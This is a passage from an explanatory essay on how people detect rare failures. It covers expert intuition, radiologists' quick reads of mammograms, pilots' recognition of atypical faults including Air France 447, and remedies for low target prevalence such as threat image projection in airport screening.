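and the same fault now gives a d′ of 2. If both people wrongly report 5% of normal readings, the newcomer catches 26% of these faults and the experienced operator 64%. A good sense of the normal can therefore raise sensitivity itself, and not just make someone readier to report. The advantage disappears if the operator mistakes the effect of the fault for the effect of the pump, since the reading will then look just as expected. This is explaining away in numerical form.

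NASA researchers Billman, Mumaw and Feary (2020) describe flight monitoring in similar terms. In *A Model of Monitoring as Sensemaking*, they argue that good monitoring is much more than a pattern for scanning the instruments. In their model, the pilot combines knowledge of how the aircraft works with what the instruments show to form a picture of the present situation. The pilot asks a question, decides where to find the answer, compares the answer with what they expected and considers whether to act. During a descent, for example, a pilot might ask whether the aircraft is slowing quickly enough to be ready for landing. Two pilots could look at the same instruments for equally long, and only the one with a question in mind might notice a problem. For much the same reason, Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, warn against relying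 on eye-tracking alone to judge how well pilots monitor.

The NASA model is a proposal about what experts do, intended as a basis for training, not evidence that they do it. If it is right, a person who never forms a question or an expectation has nothing to check the instruments against. Klein and colleagues had proposed a related hypothesis that people who receive a computer's assessment of a situation will be slower to detect the early signs of a problem than people who have to assess it themselves.

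### Half a second with a mammogram

Stories about expert intuition usually leave out the times when it was wrong. *Towards the Classification of Fireground Cues* summarises research by Crandall and Getchell-Reiter on 22 neonatal nurses, with 13 years' experience on average, who could spot babies with life-threatening infections before a blood test. Some of the cues they used did not appear in the nursing literature of the time. It would also help to know how often the nurses worried about babies who turned out to be well. Klein and colleagues recount five incidents in *Problem detection*, and none involves an expert raising a false alarm. Without data on false alarms and correct rejections, we can't tell whether experts are better than novices at telling real problems from harmless ones or just quicker to worry.

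*The Gist of the Abnormal* (Evans, Georgian-Smith and colleagues, 2013) tested radiologists' reports that they sometimes sense an image is abnormal before they find anything in it. Radiologists saw each mammogram for between a quarter of a second and two seconds, rated how abnormal it seemed from 0 to 100, and then marked where the abnormality was likely to be on an empty outline of the image. Their d′, a measure of how well they told abnormal images from normal ones, was about 1, well above chance. People without medical training scored about 0.25, which was not reliably better than guessing. Specialists who examine cells for signs of cervical cancer did slightly better on images of cells than the radiologists did on mammograms. Neither group of experts could locate the abnormality better than chance.

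Under controlled conditions, the experts noticed that something was wrong without recognising what it was. The result also suggests that they hadn't just happened to glance at the tumour, since they could then have marked it. A later paper, *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases even when viewing the mammogram of the opposite breast* (2016), by Evans, Haygood and colleagues, supports this reading. Radiologists still did better than chance when they saw only the healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other one. The texture of the whole image seems to differ in some way, and how dense the breast tissue looks doesn't fully explain the difference.

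A first impression with a d′ of 1 may be a good reason to look longer at an image, but a poor reason to call a patient back or to send her home. With a neutral criterion, a radiologist with that d′ would catch 69% of the cancers and wrongly flag 31% of the healthy women. Among 1,000 women at screening, of whom four have cancer, the radiologist would flag about 310, and only about three of those would have the disease. A flagged woman would be about twice as likely as the average woman to have cancer, but her chance would still be under 1%. Radiologists do better in ordinary reading. In Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe's laboratory session, the six radiologists took as long as they liked over a different set of cases and had a d′ of about 1.8 by the same formula.

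The experiments also don't show what the radiologists had learned. They may know well how normal breast tissue looks and react to any departure from it, as the fire officer seems to have done in the burning house. But they have also seen many images of women with cancer and may have learned how those look. Abnormal images were also far more common in the experiments than in screening, and the radiologists knew they were judging abnormality, so someone reading the two-hundredth normal mammogram of the day may learn less from the first half-second.

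### When can experts trust the feeling?

Klein, known for studying experts whose intuitions worked, wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for studying intuitions that went wrong. They set out to find where they disagreed and found that they mostly agreed. They argue that an intuition deserves trust only if two conditions hold. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to be reliable signs of what will happen, though it can still involve a good deal of luck, as poker does. The person must also have had the chance to learn those regularities through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A person's confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuition deserves trust, because people can be just as sure of themselves when neither condition holds.

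Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the psychologist Robin Hogarth's story about a doctor in the early twentieth century who seemed able to predict which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, but he didn't wash his hands in between, so he spread the disease and made his own predictions come true.

Rare failures fall short of the second condition even where the environment is perfectly regular. At the rate American airport officers find guns, an officer who screened 500 travellers a shift would find one about once in 270 shifts, or more than a year's work. An officer who missed a gun might never find out. Nobody can learn to recognise guns quickly and reliably from experience like that, let alone one unusual kind of gun. A plant operator may go a whole career without meeting a particular fault.

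Normal operation is much easier to learn from than rare failures. An operator who expects a temperature to level off after a change in load finds out within minutes whether it has, and can make thousands of such predictions in a year. Both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions can therefore hold for an operator's sense of what is normal, even if the operator has no real experience of failures. Kahneman and Klein point out that professionals are often skilled at only some parts of their job and may not know which parts those are. An experienced operator might then have good grounds to trust the feeling that something is wrong, but much weaker grounds to trust the first explanation that comes to mind. The officer in the burning house, for example, acted on such a feeling without having an explanation for it.

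Even that limited trust depends on several things. The watcher has to be making predictions, since a person who only watches a display gets no feedback. The system must also stay the same. After a major change to the equipment or software, some of what the watcher knows about normal behaviour is out of date, and they can't tell which part from how confident they feel. People also learn what normal looks like from the many predictions that come true, but learn little from them about which departures from normal are dangerous. For example, when a nurse has a bad feeling about a baby and the doctor starts antibiotics, the baby may recover whether or not there was an infection. Unless a laboratory test shows which it was, the nurse will remember the case as a success.

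## Why are unusual failures harder to recognise than typical ones?

Someone who notices that something is wrong still has to work out what it is, and some failures are much harder to identify than others. Clewley and Nixon, who asked airline pilots to rate how typical different fuel problems were, think 1970s research on categories can explain why.

The psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues argued that people treat some members of a category as better examples than others. People are quicker to confirm that a robin is a bird than that a penguin is, and they learn good examples of a category more easily. This advantage is called the typicality effect. People also rate some kinds of furniture, metals and sports, and even some numbers, as more typical than others. On an older view, which Clewley and Nixon describe in a theoretical paper, anything with all of a category's defining features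 is a member, so every member would be an equally good example.

Most people know that a penguin is a bird and are only slower to say so than for a more typical bird. A pilot facing an unusual fault may have little time to identify it, and may also get it wrong.

### A best case or a remembered case

Psychologists have two main accounts of what people compare a new case with. In the prototype account, which Rosch developed, people compare it with a generalised best case. The commander at the plastics factory did this when he matched the smoke to a general pattern instead of to one earlier fire. In the exemplar account, people compare the new case with particular cases they remember. This account works better for categories that have no obvious best case, such as supercomputers. Clewley and Nixon think that people do both, and that remembered cases gradually change the best case.

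The two accounts make different predictions about a pilot who has met a fuel leak only once, in a simulator. If the pilot compares new faults with a mental picture of a typical fuel problem, that picture will look much like an imbalance between the tanks, and one leak exercise will hardly change it. A real leak will therefore be hard to recognise, even if it looks just like the exercise. If the pilot instead compares new faults with remembered cases, the single exercise can be enough, provided the pilot still remembers it and the real leak closely resembles it.

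A small calculation with invented numbers shows how close the resemblance may have to be. Suppose that the pilot judges faults by six cues and remembers one simulated leak and 20 identical imbalances, which differ from the simulated leak on four of the cues. In a common version of the exemplar account, each cue that differs multiplies the similarity between two cases by a fraction, here 0.3. The pilot adds up the similarities for each kind of fault, and the chance of calling the new fault a leak is

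similarity to leaks ÷ (similarity to leaks + similarity to imbalances)

With each successive row of the table, the real leak differs more from the simulated one, and each changed cue looks the way it would in an imbalance.

| Cues that differ from the simulated leak | Similarity to the remembered leak | Total similarity to the 20 imbalances | Chance of answering "leak" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.16 | 86% |
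| 1 | 0.3 | 0.54 | 36% |
| 2 | 0.09 | 1.8 | 5% |

Even with one cue changed, the real leak is much more like the simulated leak than like any single imbalance. The pilot will probably call it an imbalance anyway, because they remember 20 imbalances and only one leak.

### What pilots count as typical

In the first of their three studies of pilots, Clewley and Nixon recruited 118 people from two bases of one European short-haul airline, 48 of whom rated the fuel scenarios. Besides the minor imbalance and the leak, these 48 rated a scenario in which the fuel predicted for landing kept falling. They gave it 4.52 out of 9, well above the leak but below the imbalance. A leak can cause this trend, so a pilot may find the symptom fairly ordinary and look for an ordinary cause first.

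The other 70 pilots rated three kinds of unstable approach, in which an aircraft coming in to land is outside the safety limits for its flight path or landing configuration. They rated excessive speed 5.76, excessive descent rate 4.91, and engines at idle thrust 4.74. These differences are much smaller than those between the fuel problems, and the last two scores are too close to rank.

The same 70 pilots also named their main source of knowledge about each kind of event.

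| Main source of knowledge | Fuel problems | Unstable approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Flight simulator | 46% | 18% |
| Everyday flying | 6% | 59% |
| Manuals and checklists | 23% | 10% |
| Classroom | 25% | 13% |

Clewley and Nixon see a danger in how pilots learn about both fuel faults and unstable approaches. Fuel systems rarely fail, so what pilots know about fuel faults comes largely from a few simulator exercises, which may be short and simplified. Pilots learn about unstable approaches mostly on the job, where approaches are much alike, so their idea of an approach may be too narrow to include the dangerous ones.

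Clewley and Nixon illustrate the second danger with Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 that hit the sea wall in front of a runway at San Francisco in July 2013, killing three passengers. The weather was good, and the pilots had more than 26,000 flying hours between them. About five miles out, the aircraft was 450 feet too high. The pilots put the engines at idle and descended steeply, crossed the correct path at about 400 feet and kept sinking. One of them called to abandon the landing 2.5 seconds before impact. The usual automation and landing aids were not in use, and Clewley and Nixon suggest that the approach therefore lacked the features the crew would normally have used to judge it.

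The theory may be right, but the survey gives it little support. The pilots rated approaches with one thing wrong, while flight 214 had several things wrong at once. The theory can also explain failures too easily. Under it, pilots struggle with fuel faults because they have too little experience of them, and with unstable approaches because they have a great deal of experience of the wrong sort. To test the theory, researchers would have to predict which events pilots will get wrong before seeing the results.

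### Naming a warning and choosing a response

Clewley and Nixon made predictions of that kind in their next two studies. In the second, 65 pilots from a European short-haul airline each watched brief animations of two cockpit warnings on a computer. The typical warning, "DEICE PRESS", meant low pressure in the system that removes ice. The atypical one, "ATT 1", concerned the system that tells the pilots which way the aircraft is pointing and tilting. Pilots rated the first warning 6.2 for typicality and the second 2.3. One version of each animation showed the warning for two seconds without a break, and another showed it in two separate one-second bursts. The pilots then had 15 seconds to pick what they saw from a list of six options.

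| Warning | Steady | Intermittent |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | 98% correct | 98% correct |
| Atypical | 65% correct | 42% correct |

Pilots also took longer with the atypical, intermittent warning, averaging 11.3 seconds compared with 7.0 seconds for the typical, steady one.

The researchers concluded that typicality protects pilots from the confusion that an intermittent warning causes. The accuracy scores can't show this, because the typical warning was so easy that there was hardly any room for a difference. With the atypical warning, 42 of 65 pilots answered correctly when it was steady and 27 of 65 when it was intermittent, so the odds of a correct answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) fell by about 60%. The same drop in the odds for the typical warning would have lowered its score from 98% to about 96%, only one or two more mistakes among 65 pilots. The answer times are better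 evidence for the conclusion, because intermittent presentation slowed pilots significantly more when the warning was atypical.

A more basic problem is that the study compared only two warnings. "DEICE PRESS" is nearly self-explanatory, whereas "ATT 1" is an abbreviation with a number. Two of the wrong options in each list came from the same section of the checklist as the right answer, and these may have been more confusing for one warning than for the other. Testing more pilots would measure the gap between these two warnings more precisely, but would not show whether typicality caused it.

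The third study used more events. The researchers divided 56 pilots at random into two groups of 28 and gave each group a list of eight events, four of which counted towards the score. For one group, they drew those four at random from the 169 events in the aircraft's emergency checklist. For the other, they drew them at random from the 72 events in the sections on flight controls and on instruments and automatic flight, which a senior captain had helped to pick out as atypical. The pilots had a minute to sort all eight events by the most appropriate of three responses.

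Pilots were right about 96.4% of the randomly chosen events (4 mistakes in 112 answers) and 76.8% of the atypical ones (26 mistakes in 112). They also took longer over the list with the atypical events, about 45 seconds compared with 35. The randomly chosen events had an average typicality rating of only 4.5, compared with 2.1 for the atypical ones, so pilots did clearly better even with events that were only fairly typical.

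Choosing the atypical events partly at random makes this comparison fairer than one between two hand-picked warnings. But each group still had only four events, and more of the errors seemed to involve the two flight-control faults, one in the rudder and one in a spoiler. A different selection might have produced a larger or smaller gap.

The third study's task also gave each event its official name, so it tested whether pilots knew what to do rather than whether they could recognise what was wrong. In the second study, pilots had to identify a written warning they had just seen, and in the first they only gave ratings. None of the three studies asked pilots to diagnose a fault from several instruments while flying, as they would have to do with a leak or a blocked airspeed sensor. Together, the second and third studies give reasonable evidence that pilots connect some atypical events less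 reliably with their names and responses, but only indirect evidence about diagnosis.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, France's air accident investigator, reconstructed the flight from its recorders. According to its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet, and the captain had left the cockpit to rest.

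The autopilot disconnected, and the speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The co-pilot who was flying took the controls and pulled the nose up. Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the other co-pilot said, "we've lost the speeds". Neither used the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which tells pilots to turn off the automatic systems and fly at a set nose angle and engine power. The aircraft climbed and lost speed.

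A stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected and continued for 54 seconds. The co-pilot kept pulling the nose up. The captain came back, but nobody identified the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection.

The crew therefore failed to deal with two problems, and the first was short. The left-hand speed display was wrong for 29 seconds, and all three displayed speeds agreed again about a minute after the disconnection. In a BEA simulation of roughly the first 50 seconds without the co-pilot's control movements, the aircraft rolled slowly to the left, but its nose angle and height changed little. The crew's response to the first problem led to the stall.

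In their theoretical paper, Clewley and Nixon stress how unstable the signs were. They count about 30 changes in the state of the aircraft's systems in the first 99 seconds. The guidance bars on the main displays, for example, vanished six times. The count appears to be their own, since Clewley (2018), in *How do pilots prepare for complex flight safety events?*, counts 32 changes in 102 seconds. The exact number depends on what counts as a change, but the BEA's account clearly shows that displays and warnings came and went.

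The stall warning on flight 447 did not behave as pilots would expect. A pilot who lowers the nose to recover from a stall would expect the warning to stop. Instead, the warning stopped while the aircraft was deeply stalled, because the computers no longer treated the sensor readings as valid. When the co-pilot pushed the nose down, the readings became valid and the warning started again. A pilot who took the silence as a sign of recovery would have been wrong.

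The crew's training had not prepared them for signs like these. Each of the three pilots had done one exercise on unreliable airspeed in an A330 simulator during the previous 15 months. It took place just after take-off, with no alarms and with the flight controls working normally. The real fault happened during cruise, with many alarms, and the flight controls had switched to a mode with fewer protections. Clewley and Nixon treat the exercise as a weak exemplar, a remembered case too unlike the real one to be useful. The pilots had last done stall exercises five, eight and eleven years before the accident. A prototype account would also predict trouble, since a stall at high altitude is a poor match for the low-speed stalls of basic training, so we can't use the accident to choose between the two accounts.

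The BEA examined 13 other cases of unreliable airspeed in the cruise, from five airlines that fly the A330 or the closely related A340. Four of the crews did not identify the fault correctly. Two thought that the sensors measuring the wings' angle to the air gave conflicting readings, and two judged the speeds to be "erroneous rather than unreliable", which is a small difference. In their first pilot study, Clewley and Nixon say that at least nine crews made no diagnosis or a wrong one, but the BEA's account does not support that figure.

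The BEA found no sign that any of the 13 crews had used the procedure for unreliable airspeed, but some may have recognised the fault and decided to do something else. The French title of the procedure refers to "doubtful" airspeed, and in a wider set of 17 events, some crews told investigators that they had not used it because they had no doubt that the speeds were wrong. Before the accident, Airbus had also told Air France that the steps pilots memorise were only for situations in which safety was at risk, and that this was not the case in the cruise.

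All 13 crews also kept the aircraft within its safe flying limits, even though a stall warning sounded in nine of the cases. The faults they faced were as atypical as flight 447's, and they too were slow to find the right procedure or never looked for it. An atypical fault may help explain why the crew of flight 447 never turned to the procedure, but not why they lost control when the others did not. The co-pilot's early movements of the controls do more to explain that.

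### Typical, or just familiar?

Atypical failures are usually also rare, and people have usually had little practice at recognising them. Researchers try to separate typicality, which is how good an example of its kind something is, from familiarity, which is a person's sense of how often they have met it. For example, a penguin can be very familiar to a zookeeper and still be an atypical bird.

The studies of pilots do not separate typicality from frequency. In the third study, the pilots rated how typical each event was "in flight operations", which many people would take as a question about how often it happens. The researchers also used rarity in everyday flying and in safety reports to decide which events were atypical. The pilots gave their ratings after the task, so an event may have seemed less typical because they had just struggled with it. We would expect these results if typicality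 matters, but also if people are simply worse at things they have rarely seen.

Two incidents from the theoretical paper suggest that a failure's rarity in service only partly explains why it is hard to recognise. In January 2013, an A330 hit a bird at 530 feet after taking off from Orlando, and a cockpit display showed that engine 1 had failed. The crew shut the engine down within two minutes and landed safely. Engine failures on take-off are rare, but pilots practise them often, usually in much the same form.

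The second incident involved a go-around, in which pilots break off a landing and climb away. Pilots are familiar with the manoeuvre, but they usually practise it in a simulator at about 200 feet, with one engine out, when they know it is coming. The crew of a Boeing 757 had to do an unusual version of it, unexpectedly and at about 1,250 feet with both engines working. The captain applied full power but left the autopilot following the path down to the runway. By the time he had taken over and begun to climb, the aircraft was accelerating fast. It then missed its assigned altitude and exceeded the speed limits for its flaps, by 47 knots in one case.

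Clewley and Nixon argue from such cases that pilots do well when an event resembles the form they have practised, and worse the more it differs. However, they knew how each flight had ended before they classified it. Almost any incident is unusual in some respect, so an analyst who knows that the crew struggled will look for something unusual and find it. The 757 captain may also have made a simple slip with the autopilot, which could happen in even the most typical go-around.

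Each of the three studies surveyed pilots from a single short-haul airline through an online questionnaire. Clewley and Nixon point out that long-haul pilots may find different events typical, because they make fewer landings and spend more time cruising. A senior captain chose or approved the atypical events in the second and third studies. The pilots' ratings matched his judgement, which is somewhat reassuring, but he worked for the same airline and had probably had similar training.

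Whether typicality affects recognition separately from familiarity matters for training. Pilots who have practised leaks as often as imbalances should recognise both equally well if unfamiliarity is the only problem. If typicality also matters, leaks should remain harder to recognise even after equal practice, because they have less in common with other fuel problems. None of the three studies gave pilots equal practice at typical and atypical faults and then compared how well they recognised them.

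## Does showing people more failures help them catch the rare real ones?

People see few real failures at work, so one possible remedy is to show them more, either in training or mixed in with their ordinary cases. The extra examples might make them better at telling failures from normal cases (higher sensitivity), or might only make them more willing to call any case a failure (a looser criterion). The examples are also limited to kinds of failure that are already known, and the next real one may be of a different kind.

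In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, such as having them search in pairs, making them answer more slowly, or putting several targets in one picture. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017), the only one that raised detection was a series of short bursts of searching in which targets were common and people received feedback.

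*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an experiment in which volunteers searched X-ray pictures of luggage. They first trained on 300 pictures, half of which contained a target. They then searched 1,000 pictures without feedback, and only 2% of these contained a target. Among these pictures, the researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 extra pictures. Half the pictures in each burst contained a target, and volunteers learned after each answer whether it was correct. With the bursts, they missed no larger a share of the rare targets than of the common ones. But they also raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity, meaning how well they could tell pictures with a target from pictures without one, stayed about the same.

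Caruso and colleagues attribute the effect to expectation. The volunteers received feedback only during the bursts, so they used the bursts to judge how common targets were and kept expecting many afterwards. *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022), a study of 803 users of an app for labelling medical images, also found that the prevalence and feedback in one set of skin pictures affected how people judged the next. However, Chen and Howe report that the expectation wears off over a few dozen pictures, which is why the 2007 experiment needed ten bursts, adding 400 pictures to a workload of 1,000.

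A looser criterion can be worthwhile, but it also produces more false alarms. Suppose that a radiologist with a sensitivity (d′) of 2 catches 70% of cancers, and that bursts raise this to 80% only by making the radiologist more willing to report cancer. Under the equal-width model, the false alarm rate rises from 7% to about 12%. Among 1,000 women at screening, of whom four have cancer, the radiologist finds 0.4 more cancers on average and wrongly flags about 53 more healthy women, which is roughly 130 extra false alarms for each extra cancer found.

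### Newly trained airport officers

In 2013, Wolfe and three colleagues published a test of the same idea with 125 newly trained officers of the Transportation Security Administration. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the officers looked for guns, knives and bombs in five sets of X-rayed bags. The weapons were common in the fourth set and scarce in the others. The officers were better at spotting them in the fourth set, so training had not made them immune to the low-prevalence effect. Their improvement carried over to the fifth set, when the weapons were scarce again.

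According to Chen and Howe, the officers became more willing to report targets, as the volunteers had in 2007, but their sensitivity also rose. The same happened when another team tried a burst with specialists who examine cells for signs of cervical cancer. Chen and Howe suggest that a burst raises sensitivity only where rarity has lowered it. Rarity makes people worse at telling targets from normal cases in some kinds of image. In others, including the luggage pictures of 2007, it changes only the criterion, so there is no lost sensitivity to recover. This is plausible, but practice may also have helped the officers, who had already searched three sets of bags before the weapons became common.

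People watching video also seem to miss a smaller share of threats when threats are more common. Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats* describes an experiment that simulated surveillance with several cameras. People missed about 45% of threats when only two occurred in two hours, and 25% when threats were more frequent. These figures don't show whether people were better at telling threats from harmless events or just more willing to report them.

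The bursts did help with some targets that people had not seen before. In the 2007 experiment, the guns and knives in the bursts were different examples from the rare ones. But a second remedy from the same paper suggests how far the benefit reaches. The researchers added decoys, which were common targets of another sort. Chen and Howe report that people found a rare tool more often when another tool appeared frequently. A water bottle that appeared in 44% of the pictures did nothing for a gun that appeared in 1%. (Peltier and Becker are less generous and count only the bursts as a success.)

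Practice can fail to transfer even between weapons of the same kind. The University of Illinois reported on an experiment in which 16 young adults practised finding knives in X-rayed luggage. They became more efficient, but the improvement did not carry over when the researchers changed the sizes of the knives. Arthur Kramer, who led the work, concluded that the training was mostly specific to the items people had trained on.

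### Planting weapons in real baggage

Airports add failures to everyday work on a large scale, with a technology called threat image projection. As passengers' bags pass through the X-ray machine, the system occasionally picks a weapon image at random from its library and merges it into the picture of a real bag. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it had planted one. If it had, the screener examines the bag again without the planted image. If it hadn't, staff search the bag by hand or test it for explosives. When a screener lets a planted weapon through, the system records a miss.

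*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) reports that airports plant threat images in about 1% to 4% of bags. Airports use the results mainly to check on their staff. In the European Union, screeners whose hit rate on planted images falls below a set level must do extra training, and some airports also reward or penalise screeners according to their scores.

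Because the scores had serious consequences for screeners, Buser and colleagues wanted to know whether they were a meaningful measure of performance. They analysed 1,199,838 planted images that 728 screeners at one European airport had seen over four years. The airport aimed to plant an image in 2.9% of bags. The system chose the weapon, the bag and the position at random, so some screeners could get easier images than others.

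The researchers therefore estimated the reliability of the scores, which is the share of the variation between screeners that reflects real differences in performance, not luck. They divided each screener's planted images at random into two halves and checked how closely the two hit rates agreed across screeners. Reliability grew with the number of images just as a standard formula predicts:

new reliability = (k × r) ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

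Here r is the reliability of the original score, and k is the number of images in the new score divided by the number in the original. In the first half-year, 93 images were enough for a reliability of 0.7, which is acceptable for comparing groups of screeners. Doubling the number of images would raise the reliability to (2 × 0.7) ÷ 1.7, or about 0.82. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the person.

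About 100 planted images were enough to measure a screener's hit rate with a reliability of 0.7, as long as screeners caught fewer than 90% of the images on average. Later, hit rates rose and screeners differed less from one another, and in the last half-year it took 189 images to reach the same reliability. At the rate the airport plants images, a screener sees 100 of them in about 3,450 bags.

The researchers also compared the scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to take real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their baggage. Screeners who caught more planted images also caught more real objects. For a screener whose hit rate on planted images was one standard deviation higher, the odds of passing a covert test were almost 50% higher. That would raise the detection rate in covert tests from the average of 79% to about 85%. An earlier study by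 Mitroff and colleagues found a moderate link between the two measures in one set of data and none in another, so this much larger study considerably strengthens the case for the scores.

However, the system did not record usable false alarms, because it counted every bag that a screener rejected, including those with too much liquid or a laptop left inside. Buser and colleagues therefore could not calculate sensitivity. The covert tests also counted only hits. A screener who flagged bags at the slightest doubt would do well on both measures, so some of the link between them may come from differences in how readily screeners flag bags.

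The study tests planted images as a measure of performance. It does not test whether planting them makes screeners better at finding real weapons, because it did not include a comparison with screeners who saw no planted images. Hit rates on planted images did rise over the four years, but the researchers point out that screeners may simply have become familiar with the library. The airport said it replaced at least 10% of the images each year, so many could have stayed in use throughout.

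Some evidence suggests a direct benefit. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that detection rates rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with airports that had not. Screeners also said that it made the job more engaging. The paper does not report whether false alarms rose too, and independent checks are difficult because performance data from the system are classified in the United States.

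Planted images help only if screeners treat them like real weapons. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images from the airport where they worked. The screeners thought 34% of the images looked wrong. In some, the weapon passed through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, or lay at an angle that made it seem to float. Others showed a scene that no attacker would arrange, such as a gun on top of a small purse.

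Screeners found fault with 65% of the images planted among loose items in a tray, compared with 8% of those planted in a bag or suitcase. Riz à Porta and colleagues argue that the system still serves its purpose, because screeners accepted two-thirds of the images as realistic. They also warn that screeners might start looking for signs of a bad merge instead of for weapons, which would make them better at detecting planted images but not real guns. Buser and colleagues found that hit rates were higher for planted images than in covert tests, as we would expect if some planted images were too easy to detect.

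Feedback can also mislead screeners. Buser and colleagues cite a warning that screeners may wrongly conclude that a suspicious bag is safe when they learn that the system planted nothing in it. Covert tests partly address this by reminding screeners that a weapon can be real.

### Planted tumours or a second reader

Breast screening could use planted cases too, but reading them would take time that radiologists could spend in other ways. In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each mammogram separately, and a third decides when they disagree. Chen and Howe wondered whether the second reading was worth the effort, and proposed having one radiologist read each mammogram and using the time saved for planted cases with feedback. In the 2007 experiments, a second searcher had tended to miss the same targets as the first, but a 2021 study by Kunar and colleagues found that double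 reading did reduce misses.

They tested this by having volunteers search for a faint letter T on a noisy background. A T appeared in 4% of the ordinary pictures. In the planted version, the researchers added about seven pictures with a T for every ten ordinary ones, which raised the prevalence to 44%. They told the volunteers about the planted pictures, since a hospital could not deceive its radiologists, and gave feedback only on those pictures. Volunteers searched for an average of 22.8 seconds before answering "absent" when there were planted pictures, compared with 13.5 seconds when there were none.

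They also became more willing to report a target. In a statistical analysis, the odds were about 11 to 1 that planting had loosened their criterion for reporting a target compared with double reading, but only about 3 to 1 that it had raised sensitivity. In a second experiment, the volunteers looked for fuzzy discs that resembled malignant tumours and ignored sharp-edged discs that resembled harmless ones. Planting again raised both hits and false alarms, and sensitivity was about the same as with double reading. Chen and Howe had hoped to move on to a clinical trial but concluded that they could not recommend one.

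This negative result has limits. Chen and Howe compared planting with a second reader, not with a single reader who had no help, so planting could have helped even though it didn't beat a second reader. Only 13 volunteers in each experiment read the planted pictures. The review process also differed between the two arrangements. With planted cases, two reviewers could look at anything the reader flagged, and the case counted as reported if either agreed. With double reading, a single reviewer decided when the readers disagreed. Some of the extra hits and false alarms may therefore have come from the reviewing. All the planted targets were also of the same kind as the real ones, so the experiments didn't test whether planting helps people spot a tumour with an unfamiliar appearance.

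### Practice on one target, search for another

Becker and colleagues tested directly whether planted examples of one target help people find a different one. They used probe trials, which are test items planted one at a time throughout an ordinary search task. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a T among Ls, with a T on 10% of the ordinary trials. Each student did the task once with extra trials and once without. About half of the students got the 50 extra trials in a single burst, and half of those trials had a T. The other students got the extra trials scattered through the task, and every extra trial had a T. After each extra trial, the screen showed whether there had been a T and circled it if so.

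Both methods raised the hit rate on ordinary trials by about the same amount, with no measurable rise in false alarms. Scattered probes have practical advantages because they never take a person away from the job for long and could show an employer when someone's performance starts to slip.

In the second experiment, 160 students searched for either of two targets, a T among Ls or an O among Qs. Each target appeared on 10% of the ordinary trials, and the researchers varied how many of the 50 probes showed each one. Because the probes change how common a target is overall, the second column of the table gives its frequency across ordinary trials and probes combined. The gain is the rise in hits on ordinary trials, divided by how much that rise varied from person to person.

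| Share of probes that showed the target | How common the target became overall | Gain in hits, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | −0.16 |
| 20% | 12.5% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 20% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 27.5% | 0.60 |
| 100% | 32.5% | 0.82 |

Students who practised on one rare target did not get better at finding the other, which never appeared in the probes, even though they were looking for both at once. The small drop in the first row could easily be due to chance, though a drop would make sense, because the 50 probes of the practised target made the other a smaller share of all the targets shown.

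A third experiment used an eye tracker to find out why. In it, 32 students searched among 24 items, and 80% of the probes showed one of the two targets. With probes, the students caught 75.6% of the targets, up from 68.0%. The share of targets that they never looked at fell from 17.8% to 12.5%, while the share that they looked at but failed to report did not reliably change. Probes changed which items the students looked at first, but did not lead them to look at more items before giving up. Students looked at the Qs early in the search if most of the probes showed an O, and at the Ls if most showed a T. Becker and colleagues concluded that probes mainly guide attention towards things that resemble the probed target.

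This would be a gain in sensitivity, because people who look in better places find more targets without lowering their standard of evidence. Becker and colleagues make this claim cautiously, because their students raised too few false alarms to calculate d′. In a fourth experiment, hits rose from 68.7% to 74.4% with probes. If the false alarm rate without probes was 1% and the students had only become readier to report, the equal-width model predicts that false alarms would rise to about 1.5%, which would be easy to miss. The eye movements are therefore better evidence of improved sensitivity than the lack of extra false alarms.

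The fourth experiment also tested whether probes need feedback to work. They worked without it for the target that appeared in most of them, but for the other target, which appeared in 20% of the probes, hits rose only with feedback. The researchers suggest that probes work by making a target seem more common. Feedback helps because people miss about 30% of the probes without it, and a missed probe can't change what they expect. Becker and colleagues therefore recommend immediate feedback, especially on missed probes.

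Planting a weapon in 2.9% of bags may help less than that figure suggests if the gain depends on how often each particular target appears. In the phone game that Mitroff and Biggs analysed, players seemed to respond to how common each item was, according to the Association for Psychological Science. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, guns made up 10% to 15% of the image library. If the system drew evenly on the library, it planted a gun in only about one bag in 230 to 350. Around 60% to 65% of the images showed bombs, so screeners practised mainly on those.

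Practice with bombs might still help people find guns. Becker and colleagues chose their two targets to have as little in common as possible, one made of straight lines and the other of curves. Real weapons share more features, and practice with a varied mixture of them might lead people to look for weapons in general. The decoy experiment, in which one tool helped with another, gives this idea some support. But nobody has shown that such a mixture helps people find a weapon that is missing from it and looks like none of the others.

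### Changing what people believe about their misses

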